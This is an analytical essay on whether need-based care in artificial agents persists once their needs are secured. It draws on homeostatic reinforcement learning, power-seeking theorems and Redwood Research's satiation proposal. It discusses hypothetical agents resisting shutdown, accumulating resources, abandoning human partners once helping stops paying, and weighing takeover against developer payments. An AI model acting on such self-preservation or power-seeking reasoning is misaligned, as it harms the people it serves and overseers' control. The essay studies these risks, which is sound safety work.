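# What happens to an agent's care for others when it no longer has needs of its own

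## Two proposals for making artificial agents care

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Engineers increasingly want such agents to look after people, for instance in elder care or after a disaster. An agent that works in a changing world will meet situations its instructions don't cover, and it would help if the agent cared about the people involved. Care here means a lasting motive to protect another's well-being, even when doing so requires a sacrifice. A robot that brings a patient's medicine only when it gives up nothing by making the trip, for example, does not care about the patient.

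One way to produce such a motive, proposed mostly by neuroscientists, is to give agents bodies or internal states that can fail, so that they experience need and respond to it in others. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, would instead make concern for people part of what the agent finds rewarding, whether or not it has a body. Basing care on need is awkward because a capable agent gets better at meeting its needs. An agent that could guarantee its own energy and repairs, or rewrite the internal states that register need, might lose the basis of its care for others.

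### How need becomes reward

An agent maintains homeostasis by keeping internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within the range it needs to go on working. The human body keeps its core temperature near 37 °C, and such a target value is called a set point. A walker who comes in from a winter storm with a core temperature of 35 °C is two degrees below the set point, and wants a warm room far more than someone who has been sitting in one all afternoon. Psychologists call this urge a drive. Clark Hull's theory, the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that food, water and warmth reward an animal because they reduce a drive.

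Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They joined it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In the homeostatic version it comes from the state of the body, as the fall in drive from one moment to the next. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

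reward = β(D now − D next)

D is the drive, a number that is zero at the set point and grows as internal conditions move away from it. β is a scaling constant that Keramati and Gutkin's own formula does not include.

To calculate D, Keramati and Gutkin take the gap between each internal condition and its set point, raise it to a power n, add up the results and take the m-th root, with n larger than m and m larger than 1. If n is 4, m is 2 and temperature is the only condition, D is the square of the gap. The walker then starts with a drive of 4. Taking β as 1, the first degree of warming cuts the drive to 1 and gives a reward of 3. The second cuts it to 0 and gives a reward of 1. A third degree overshoots to 38 °C and gives a reward of −1. The same amount of warming is therefore more rewarding to a colder person, and its reward is negative for someone already warm enough. Animals behave in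 much the same way, as rats work harder for food the hungrier they are.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that maximises this reward over time minimises its deviations from the set point, provided it gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones. Without that weighting, gains and losses along the way cancel, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes.

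At the set point there is no drive left to reduce, so the reward is zero, but an agent can still act on a need it expects. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals were given a distinctive cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature dropped significantly. Over eight days they learned to start warming up at the cue, and the drop gradually disappeared. But the formula gives an agent no reason to act when it has no deviation from the set point and expects none, and nothing in the formula concerns others.

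### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed building robots on this biological pattern. They complained that AI research tends to treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Their agent would have an overriding goal of its own, to keep itself going. It would also have an equivalent of feeling, an internal record of its body's condition that helps it decide what to do. Its body would come from soft robotics, which builds machines out of flexible materials. ScienceAlert quotes Man and Damasio as starting their design by "introducing vulnerability". Nerdist quotes them as expecting the machines to behave better even if they never reach inner experience in the human sense.

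An agent is vulnerable to the degree that events can damage its ability to keep itself going. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that earlier "homeostatic" machines lacked this vulnerability, because they only kept an arbitrary number within a range and worked no differently if it strayed. To show the difference, they built a small neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate (how far each new example shifts its connections), and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network chose whether to "ingest" the current digit, and so change its learning rate, after simulating how well it would do on recent examples at the new rate. A mistake about a digit could therefore make the network worse at recognising the next ones.

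Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits. With few or no swaps, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. With a swap every hundred digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving. This is decent evidence, on a toy problem, that exposure to the consequences of its own errors can help a learner adapt. The experiment did not test care, because the network had nobody to care for.

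A machine that wants to survive is also a worry. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post on the proposal, points out that the lack of a survival instinct was one of the more reassuring things about AI. The post relays Man and Damasio's answer, which is that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous provided that it could also know the feelings of others. They offer two rules for such a robot, to feel good and to feel empathy. A drive to look after one's own body does not by itself produce empathy, so the empathy has to come from learning or from further design.

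In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the same university, Damasio says that an empathic AI must not only know what others feel but also plan as if harm to them were happening to itself. Crable describes a design in which certain internal variables represent the machine's "integrity" or "health". Bad actions upset the balance of these variables, and good ones steady it. By the standard of the 2022 paper, this makes the machine vulnerable only if upsetting the variables actually impairs it. Otherwise, the design just rewards good behaviour in the ordinary way and describes the reward in medical terms.

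In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and has neglected affect (the feeling itself). Crable explains that human sociopaths can learn, purely intellectually, how to react to other people's emotions, and that this hardly stops them from doing harm. An AI does not even fear for itself, as a sociopath does. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that protecting human welfare requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

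The first half of this argument looks right. Recognizing an emotion doesn't give an agent a motive to respond to it, and in Yoshida and Man's simulations agents reliably shared food only under homeostatic coupling, which adds a partner's drive, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. The claim that care requires vulnerability is weaker. A sociopath lacks one source of concern for others, but an engineer might be able to give an artificial agent a different one.

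### Social drives as the alternative

Byrnes proposes giving artificial agents something like the social instincts that evolution gave humans. According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and acquires knowledge from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering system, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which generates the rewards that train the learning system. Some of those rewards are for food and warmth, and others are for play, exploration and bonding with other people. A designer could write comparable social drives into an agent's reward function, the part of the design that calculates reward. Byrnes has named two such drives. Sympathy Reward responds to the belief that someone the agent likes is happy or suffering, and Approval Reward responds to how someone the agent admires feels about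 the agent. Neither depends on the agent's own bodily needs. Man and Damasio, by contrast, hoped that a robot's basic goals and values would be "organically discovered", a phrase reproduced by the Genetic Literacy Project. The details of Byrnes's theory of the brain are far from confirmed, and he has in mind a future AI that learns continuously, as brains do, more than today's language models.

### Built-in rewards and learned desires

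Both proposals leave much to learning, and it matters what is built in and what is learned. A built-in reward is part of the agent's design, while a learned desire is for something the agent has come to want because reward followed it. For example, coins relieve neither hunger nor cold, but people come to want money when they find that it buys food and heating. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, food is rewarding because it reduces drive, and the agent learns to find whatever predicts food or leads to it rewarding too.

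Further experience can weaken a learned response. On the ninth day of the ethanol experiment, the animals received the cue but no ethanol. Their temperature still rose above normal, and the response weakened only after four such sessions. The learned response persisted for a while after the reason for it was gone, but a change in circumstances was enough to weaken it. Changing a built-in reward requires someone, possibly the agent itself, to change the agent.

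A built-in reward need not track a bodily need, either. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to their formula for very tasty food, so that the reward becomes the fall in drive plus T. They simulated an agent that started fifty units below its set point. With ordinary food, it rose to the set point and settled there. With tastier food of the same nutritional content, it rose past the set point and stayed above it, because T still added reward after the need was met. Keramati and Gutkin were modeling binge eating, but a social drive is also a source of reward that does not shrink to zero as the agent's own needs are satisfied.

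Innate and learned responses are hard to separate in people. The Asterisk essay gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Evolution can hardly have built the concept of a scientist into the brainstem. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering system's reactions from thoughts in the learning system, and so link innate reactions to new concepts. On this account, the capacity for shame is innate, and experience determines who can trigger it.

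The same distinction shows where care comes from in each proposal. If an agent's reward depends only on the state of its own body, its concern for people has to be a desire it learned because helping them kept it charged and in repair. The alternative is to add something to the reward, as homeostatic coupling does. With social drives, concern is in the reward function from the start, and the agent learns whom to be concerned about and how to help. Taking away the agent's bodily needs removes the reward that taught the learned desire but, at least in theory, leaves a social drive intact.

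### An agent that outgrows its needs

In the most recent statement of the vulnerability proposal, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that agents which can be damaged, and can reach states from which they never recover, will be driven to increase their empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its own future states. They call an agent maximally healthy if its way of acting ensures that it stays intact, apart from ageing and similar effects. They also observe that greater empowerment can reduce vulnerability. Such agents are therefore working to reduce the vulnerability that was supposed to make them care. Christov-Moore and colleagues do give these agents a reason to protect others, chiefly that cooperation keeps more futures open to everyone involved, but that reason applies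 only while an agent still gains from having the others around.

No known system has gone through this change. Present AI models have no such needs to lose. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni says that they have no persistent internal state that regulates their behaviour over time. The agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations do have needs, but they never lose them, because they use up energy for as long as the program runs. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and has to come from theory, small simulations, studies of humans and the behaviour of present AI models. If care comes from need, what is left of it when the need is gone, and do social drives avoid the problem?

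## Satisfied, secured and eliminated needs

A delivery robot with a full battery does not need to charge right now. If its owner lays a cable under its whole route to charge it as it drives, it never has to plan a charging stop again, though it would still halt if the cable failed. If engineers rebuilt it to work without a battery, it would have nothing to charge. These situations are easy to confuse, but care that depends on need might survive in one and not in another.

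A need is satisfied when the internal condition is at its set point, so D is zero for the moment. It is secured when D will stay at or very near zero no matter which of the agent's usual options it takes, so the need no longer makes one option better than another. It is eliminated when a redesign has removed the condition, so there is no longer a set point or a D.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates agents that are rewarded for moving their energy closer to a set point. An agent's energy s has a set point of 0, falls by 0.003 at every step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food. The drive is D = s², and the reward is the reduction in D multiplied by β, which is 100. Ignoring the energy lost at each step, an agent that eats at s = −0.3 lowers D from 0.09 to 0.04 and earns a reward of 5. The next two pieces earn 3 and 1 and bring it to the set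 point. A fourth would overshoot and earn −1.

At the set point the need is satisfied, but only briefly. After a hundred steps without food the agent's energy is back at −0.3, so even a full agent has a reason to stay near food if it plans ahead. If the agent is connected to a supply that adds 0.003 at every step, its energy stays at 0, no act of self-maintenance earns it any reward, and eating a piece of food reduces its reward by 1. A hundred steps after someone disconnects the supply, a meal earns it 5 again. The need was still there while it was secured, whereas no such change could bring back an eliminated need.

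Some cases are harder to classify. A robot that runs on mains power has no battery to charge, but it still needs energy and depends on the grid for it. A robot with a warehouse of spare batteries that it must guard day and night hasn't secured its supply, because guarding takes up the time that charging used to. Whether a need is secured also depends on which options one counts. The robot on the charging route would still lose a great deal by tearing up the cable, so a secured need rules out a few acts but doesn't help the robot choose among the rest. An agent that resets its gauge to zero as the battery drains has changed only the reading, and will still stop when the charge runs out. Because any working machine uses energy, a redesign can eliminate particular needs but hardly all of them. As a physical agent grows more capable, its needs are therefore likely to become secured rather than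 eliminated.

### Why a capable agent secures its needs

The reward formula already favours security. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward. Adding up the rewards of an agent that runs indefinitely then gives

total reward = β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent can't change D₀, and every later drive above zero counts against it. Starting from the set point, the best total it can get is 0, and only a drive that stays at 0 gives that total. It would gain nothing by going hungry on purpose to enjoy the meals. Sinking from 0 to −0.3 costs 9, and the three pieces of food that restore it earn 9, but they come later and so weigh less. This is a small instance of the equivalence that Keramati and Gutkin proved between seeking reward and keeping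 the body stable. A guaranteed supply is therefore the best outcome the objective allows.

If someone painlessly switches off an agent at its set point, it collects no further reward, so its total is 0, the same as with a guaranteed supply. The formula alone therefore gives an agent a reason to maintain its energy level while it runs, but no reason to keep running. A preference for survival has to come from counting termination itself as a loss. Christov-Moore and colleagues do this by defining the homeostatic drive as a drive to avoid terminal states, from which an agent can never recover. The vulnerability proposal includes this preference, so we can assume it in the rest of the argument.

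Agents without homeostatic rewards may also come to protect themselves. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. (Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but they are not the number D.) Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer play, and collects matter and energy so that it can play more or better chess.

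A homeostatic agent has a more direct reason to protect itself than the chess robot does, because maintaining itself is already its goal. The chess robot can always use more energy, but the homeostatic agent loses reward if it takes in too much. It benefits instead from more reliable access to the same amount, through a second charger, spare parts or perhaps control of the power station.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it at a state s as

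power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the greatest total reward an agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in permanent shutdown can receive only that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can choose the higher of two rewards, so its power is 2/3.

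Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power under most reward functions, and that optimal behaviour tends to keep options open. In their small example environment, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, including shutdown. Across all possible shuffles of the rewards among the states, shutdown is strictly the best of the four in at most a quarter. For an agent maximising its long-run average reward, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) therefore raises the lower bound on the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown there from half to three-quarters.

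The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always acts optimally, and environments with the right symmetries. "Most" refers to the shuffles of a reward function, but engineers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from agents with permuted values. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland and never coming back. If a sophisticated agent would regard Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

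These are good objections to predicting an AI takeover from the theorems. They weaken the claim about homeostatic agents much less, because we know those agents' reward function and can check directly that it favours a guaranteed supply. The theorems mainly suggest that many kinds of agent share this tendency. An agent with social drives would probably want a reliable source of power too, since it can't look after anyone when it is switched off. Thorstad points out that seeking power in this sense is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. Securing its own needs is therefore no sign that an agent lacks care, and it threatens that care only if the care depended on having those needs.

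### How control adds to security

Christov-Moore and colleagues connect survival to control through empowerment, which has an exact formula. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the version for a single step:

empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is what the agent's sensors register at the next step, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing A would reveal about S′. Empowerment is the largest value I can take across all the probabilities p(A) with which the agent could choose its actions.

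If a robot has four moves, and each reliably takes it to a different room, its empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one room from four. When its battery is low and only two of the rooms are within range, its empowerment drops to 1 bit. When the battery is flat, every command has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. A guaranteed energy supply keeps its empowerment at 2 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore want to secure its energy even if it had no drive for energy as such.

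The maximum in the formula scores a situation and does not predict what the agent will do in it. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the probabilities that achieve the maximum differ from those an empowerment-seeking agent acts on. The time horizon also matters. A robot that looked one step ahead might run its battery flat to keep all four rooms within range, while one that looked a thousand steps ahead would go and recharge. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the measure to whole sequences of actions, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

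Empowerment ignores whether the reachable futures are good, and it counts only influence that the agent's sensors can detect. But in practice, much as in the other arguments, a mortal agent's own motives push it towards removing the vulnerability that was meant to support its care.

### What remaining risk can do

A defender of the vulnerability proposal can reply that no supply is ever guaranteed, so need never quite disappears. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' account, a physical agent drifts towards terminal states unless it keeps using energy to avoid them, and its control over its own sensors, motors and judgement is imperfect because it is itself part of the world.

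A far-sighted agent would have to take small risks seriously. In another of Yoshida and Man's simulations, each agent has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move until a partner feeds it. Over 2,000 steps, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. For an agent at the set point, with β at 100, an accident carries a penalty of 49, or about 0.025 per step on average. This is small beside the reward of 5 that a hungry agent gets from a meal, but it accumulates over many steps.

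An agent that still faces a risk of accidents can protect itself by keeping a partner alive and nearby, and this kind of dependence might support helping. It can also protect itself with armour, or with a mechanism that lets it feed itself when it can't move. Each tenfold cut in the accident rate cuts the average harm from accidents tenfold, so eventually the agent would lose more from almost any sacrifice for its partner than from the accidents. The remaining risk can sustain care only if treating other people well reduces that risk enough to make up for what the agent gives up to do so.

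Risk can also work directly against care. Yoshida and Man's simplest simulation has two agents, a Possessor with access to food and a Partner without. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. An agent's energy is High or Low, and without food a High agent falls to Low with probability 0.1. Because of this risk, a Possessor that cares only about its own energy does best to eat at every step, even when its energy is High, so the Partner starves.

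If the probability were zero, a Possessor with High energy would stay at High whatever it did, so eating and passing would be equally good for it. Securing its need would remove its reason to keep the food from the Partner, but would not give it a reason to hand the food over.

### Indifference and hostility

An agent in that position is indifferent to the Partner, not hostile. Homeostatic coupling puts a weight w on a partner's drive. If w is positive, the Partner's hunger is bad for the Possessor, which gives the Possessor a reason to help. If w is zero, the Partner's hunger makes no difference to it. Only a negative w would give it a reason to starve the Partner as an end in itself. If care depends on need, w falls to zero when the need disappears, and nothing in the argument makes it negative.

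An indifferent agent can still be deadly. Omohundro's chess robot takes matter and energy from people without wishing them harm, because its goal gives no weight to harming them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but admit that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power disempowers other agents. There is some reason to think it often doesn't. Thorstad reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans may close off options for the agent, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An indifferent agent with a secure supply of resources might leave people alone, but a robot in elder care that did so would be failing at its job.

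### Satiable needs as a safety measure

Some researchers see the fading of a satisfied need as an advantage. An agent whose goals can be satisfied can stop once they are, whereas one that always wants more has a reason to take over whatever resources it can reach. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces tests built around this idea, a set of small grid worlds in which agents have to balance several objectives. Some of these objectives are bounded and modelled on biological needs, so too much is as much of a failure as too little.

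Homeostatic goals limit how much of a thing an agent wants, as the −1 for overeating showed, but they don't by themselves limit how hard it works to secure it. An agent with full batteries and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them can still gain by building a stronger fence. Having several goals helps limit this effort, because working on the fence takes time from goals that are further from their targets, unless the agent can delegate the fence to a helper that never stops building.

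Language models have trouble even with the easier part, stopping when they have enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave them long, simple control tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it and keeping one or several conditions near a target. The models clearly understood the objectives and often behaved sensibly for many steps, but then began ignoring the targets and, when they had several objectives, maximising just one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models hadn't merely lost track of the task, because their failures systematically resembled those of runaway optimisers. Stronger models have appeared since, and the bounded targets were instructions rather than built-in needs. Still, the results suggest that an agent can fail to stop at enough even when it understands that it should.

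Even a perfect score on such tasks would show restraint, not care. A model that keeps its own energy at the target or leaves enough fish in the lake to harvest next year has done nothing for anyone else's sake. Care would show in what the agent gave up for others, and an agent that simply has enough may give up nothing. Restraint is still worth having because it lowers the risk from an indifferent agent.

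*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to preferences that developers never meant to create. An AI trained by reward might come to want high scores for their own sake, and high scores are easy for developers to give. Refusing to give them would needlessly turn a potentially cooperative AI into an adversary. The essay compares such preferences to hunger, which good people also feel, although almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat.

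The proposal is for developers to offer the AI a payment that it values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and to keep paying unless they catch it undermining their control. In theory, an AI that wanted nothing but cheap outcomes would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will go on paying. If it were 90% confident, that threshold would be about 89%. The hard part is finding out what an AI wants. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

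Satisfying one of an agent's preferences gives its other motives more influence over its behaviour, much as people concentrate better on their work when they aren't hungry. If an AI's other motives are helpful, it becomes more helpful. But in the essay's example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitiously misaligned, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine its behaviour. Satisfying an agent's needs can therefore give more influence to care that already has some other source. But if an agent helped people only to be fed, feeding it would remove its motive for helping.

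Redwood Research makes the same point with dogs. A hungry dog obeys its trainer as long as obedience is the best way to get food, but much less reliably when the trainer can't see it or it has found a spilled stash. The essay's version of satiation keeps the AI's preferences satisfied but not secured, because the developers can stop satisfying them. That threat is part of what keeps the AI cooperative, and it is empty once the AI can guarantee its own supply. Redwood Research accepts that satiation does not scale indefinitely, and that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

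## Care that rests on needing others

Two climbers on the same rope check each other's knots even if they dislike each other, because each one's safety depends on the other. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that artificial agents can start from this kind of motive and develop real care. Their argument, first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, has several steps, and some of them weaken more than others when an agent secures its needs.

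### From mortality to partnership

A mortal agent has to keep its options open to stay out of terminal states, because it can't know in advance which options it will need. Other agents affect which options it has. If a robot breaks a wheel, a colleague can carry it to the workshop or leave it in the road. The robot therefore has to learn how its colleagues' bodies work and what they need, and it benefits from keeping them in good condition.

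The last step is to explain how this self-interest could turn into care, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call a "slippery slope toward other-regard". They define the self as whatever an agent reliably controls. People count a hand as their own partly because it moves when they want it to, and a partner who responds reliably could come to count as part of the self too. The agent would then protect the partner as it protects its own hand.

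A capable agent might not stay mortal enough for any of this to apply. Greater empowerment can lower vulnerability, though Christov-Moore and colleagues give a reason to think that some will remain. An agent can adapt to a drastically new situation only if the situation can change it, and anything that can improve it can also harm it. But an agent could be open to change without risking much if it tried each change on a copy of itself and restored an earlier version when the copy went wrong. With good backups, few changes would threaten its ability to keep going, so it would hardly be vulnerable.

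The wish for options survives better because it has no set point, so an agent with a guaranteed supply might still want more of them. But the claim that partners provide them weakens. If a robot can reach four rooms and a person unlocks the door to four more, the robot gains from having that person around. Once it can open the door itself, it can reach all eight rooms with or without the person.

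An agent that is better than people at everything might still gain from trading with them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off employing one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. This reason depends on her being unable to make another surgeon. An agent that can copy itself, or build a machine that does the secretary's work for less than the secretary's food and rent, has no such reason to keep people employed, let alone to look after those who can't work.

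Counting a partner as part of oneself does not guarantee the partner's safety either. A robot may replace its own worn arm as soon as a better one is available. If an agent counts as part of itself whatever it can reliably control, it includes people only while they are reliable. It would include an obedient assistant more readily than one who argues, and would exclude many patients with dementia. Christov-Moore and colleagues also include in their measure of empowerment how accurately an agent can predict the results of its actions. An agent can improve those predictions by understanding people better or by limiting what they can do.

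One simulation they cite looks more promising. Its agent shares a world with a pet and tries to keep its own future actions and situations as varied as possible. When the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more, although its objective did not include helping. This motive did not depend on any need that the pet had to meet, so a guaranteed energy supply would not remove it. But the pet's movements counted because they added to the variety the agent was seeking, and the pet's comfort did not count, so the same motive could lead the agent to keep a tired pet moving.

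In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents without coupling failed to help, so being vulnerable together was not enough to produce care. In the simplest of these simulations, however, the Partner had nothing to offer the Possessor in return. Care might be more likely when agents need each other.

### When helping stops paying

A simple model shows how quickly an agent's interest in a partner can fade. In each period, let p be the chance that the agent breaks down in a way it can't repair alone, r the chance that a partner it has helped will rescue it, and L what it loses if nobody does. Helping costs c. If a partner it hasn't helped never comes to the rescue, helping pays when

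p × r × L > c

Suppose that r is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 1. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking down gains 4 by helping and gives up 1. At 1.25% the gain equals what it gives up, and below that the agent does better to let its partner go. An agent that breaks down once in every hundred periods is therefore still far from invulnerable but no longer has a reason to help.

An agent that gives more weight to the future has more reason to help its partner. If each period of running is worth 1 to the agent, and γ is again its discount for delay, its whole future is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999. When L is 10,000, the agent benefits from helping as long as the chance of a breakdown is above 0.000125, or one period in 8,000. Christov-Moore and colleagues have far-sighted agents like this in mind.

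But an agent that values its future a hundred times as much also has a hundred times as much reason to protect it by other means. Suppose a far-sighted agent has a 0.001 chance of breaking down. With a partner, it expects to lose 2 per period to breakdowns that end without a rescue, and it gives up another 1 to help the partner. If an upgrade cuts the chance to 0.0001, the agent expects to lose only 1 per period on its own. The upgrade therefore saves it 2 per period, which over a long future justifies giving up a lot to get it. After the upgrade, the partner is no longer worth keeping, because the agent would give up 1 per period in help to save just 0.8.

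An agent's doubt about its own risk estimate can keep the partner useful for longer. An agent may believe that its chance of breaking down is 0.01% but allow a 5% chance that it has overlooked something and the true figure is 50%. Its overall estimate is then about 2.5%, and helping is worthwhile again even when L is 100. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents that have experienced irreversible damage to become cautious about drastic decisions, and getting rid of people would be very hard to reverse. A cautious agent might therefore keep people around as insurance, which wouldn't require any affection for them. It would need only enough of them, in good enough condition, to be useful in an emergency.

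The partner in these examples is also fit and hard to replace. If an agent has five partners, each with an independent 0.8 chance of rescuing it, the chance that at least one does is 99.97%, compared with 99.84% for four partners. The fifth partner therefore adds only 0.128 percentage points, and r should be this difference. A frail patient might have only a 1% chance of being able to rescue a robot.

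| Whom the agent would help | Added chance of rescue | Helping pays if the chance of breakdown exceeds (L = 100) | Same, with L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single able partner | 80% | 1.25% | 0.0125% |
| One of five able partners | 0.128% | never pays | 7.8% |
| A single frail patient | 1% | never pays | 1% |

An agent that helps people because it needs them has the weakest reason to help those who most need care, even while the agent itself is still vulnerable. This is a problem for elder care. The agent might look after a patient to stay on good terms with the nurse who charges its battery, but then it has a reason to help only where the nurse would notice, and only for as long as it needs the nurse.

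### Beings that need nobody

In Aristotle's *Politics*, families form to supply everyday wants, villages to supply more than that, and states when several villages together come close to supplying everything. Someone who has no need of society "must be either a beast or a god", and is no part of a state. But Aristotle also says that nature gives everyone a social instinct, and that the state begins in the bare needs of life but continues for the sake of a good life. On this account, need brings people together but isn't the only reason they stay together.

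In the same discussion, Aristotle includes natural rulers and their subjects among those who cannot exist without each other, and concludes that master and slave have the same interest. Slave owners did depend on the people they enslaved, but that dependence gave them as much reason to stop those people leaving as to keep them alive.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He argues that we would owe them no justice, and that they would keep their possessions only with our permission, because the rules of justice exist for their usefulness and would be of no use to us here. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures could still obey, hand over what they had and resent their position. They would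 have something like social relations with their masters, but no part in the conventions that create rights and duties. People might be in much the same position with an AI that did not need them.

Hume thinks the laws of humanity would still require us to treat the creatures gently, though only our compassion would restrain us. In another of the book's thought experiments, nature supplies everyone with all they could want. Justice would again be pointless, but every other social virtue would flourish. So for Hume, when need ends, people lose the regard for others that rests on mutual advantage, but their compassion stays as strong as before or grows stronger. An agent that had no compassion to begin with would be left with no regard for others. Hume describes such a being, which could preserve itself unaided and loved only itself, and says it would put itself before every other being whenever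 it could.

In 2012 the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed how needing others could have led people to care about them, beyond calculating the benefits of helping. According to their interdependence hypothesis, early humans came to rely on food that they could get only by working together, so each had a direct interest in the others' well-being. Individuals who helped good partners and avoided cheats did better, and evolution favoured the motives behind this behaviour. Later, competition between groups extended those motives from foraging partners to whole communities. If this is right, people now inherit a concern for others that evolved from need over many generations, and they feel it without first working out whether helping will benefit them. An artificial agent that faces need only within its own lifetime has no such inherited concern unless someone builds it in.

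### Do richer people help less?

Money lets people buy help that others have to ask their neighbours for. If people help because they need others, richer people should help less. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) calls this a risk management perspective, in which people with few resources learn to share risks by building networks of mutual aid. The rival view is that people with more resources help more because they can better afford to.

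Piff, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Having less, giving more*, found that people of lower social class were more generous, as the risk management view predicts. Their four studies had between 80 and 155 participants each. Lower-class participants gave more points to a stranger in a dictator game, in which one player divides the points and the other has no say. They also favoured donating a larger share of income to charity, gave more to an assigned stranger in a trust game, and were more willing to give up time for a lab partner who had arrived late.

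The result has not held up well. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, used large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, with up to 37,136 people in a single study. Higher-class people were more likely to donate, gave a larger percentage of their family income, volunteered more and were more helpful in everyday situations. Lower-class people did not score higher in any of the eight studies. Korndörfer and colleagues explain that poor people can appear to give a larger share of their income when the figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. Counting only donors, one American survey found that those in the lower income groups gave 4.3% of their income and those in the highest group gave 2.1%. FORRT's entry for *Having less, giving more*, in an atlas of replication attempts,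 records one follow-up, from 2020, as a failure. It consisted of two preregistered studies, and the first closely copied the original dictator game with Californian students.

People may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, and the rich may feel more pressure to do so. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this problem by observing people who did not know they were in an experiment. They delivered envelopes addressed to somebody else to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and the poor ones about €27,000. The envelopes were semi-transparent, so the household could see a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, with either cash or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households returned 81% of the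 envelopes and poor households 38%. The gap remained for envelopes containing the bank card, of which rich households returned 86% and poor households 48%.

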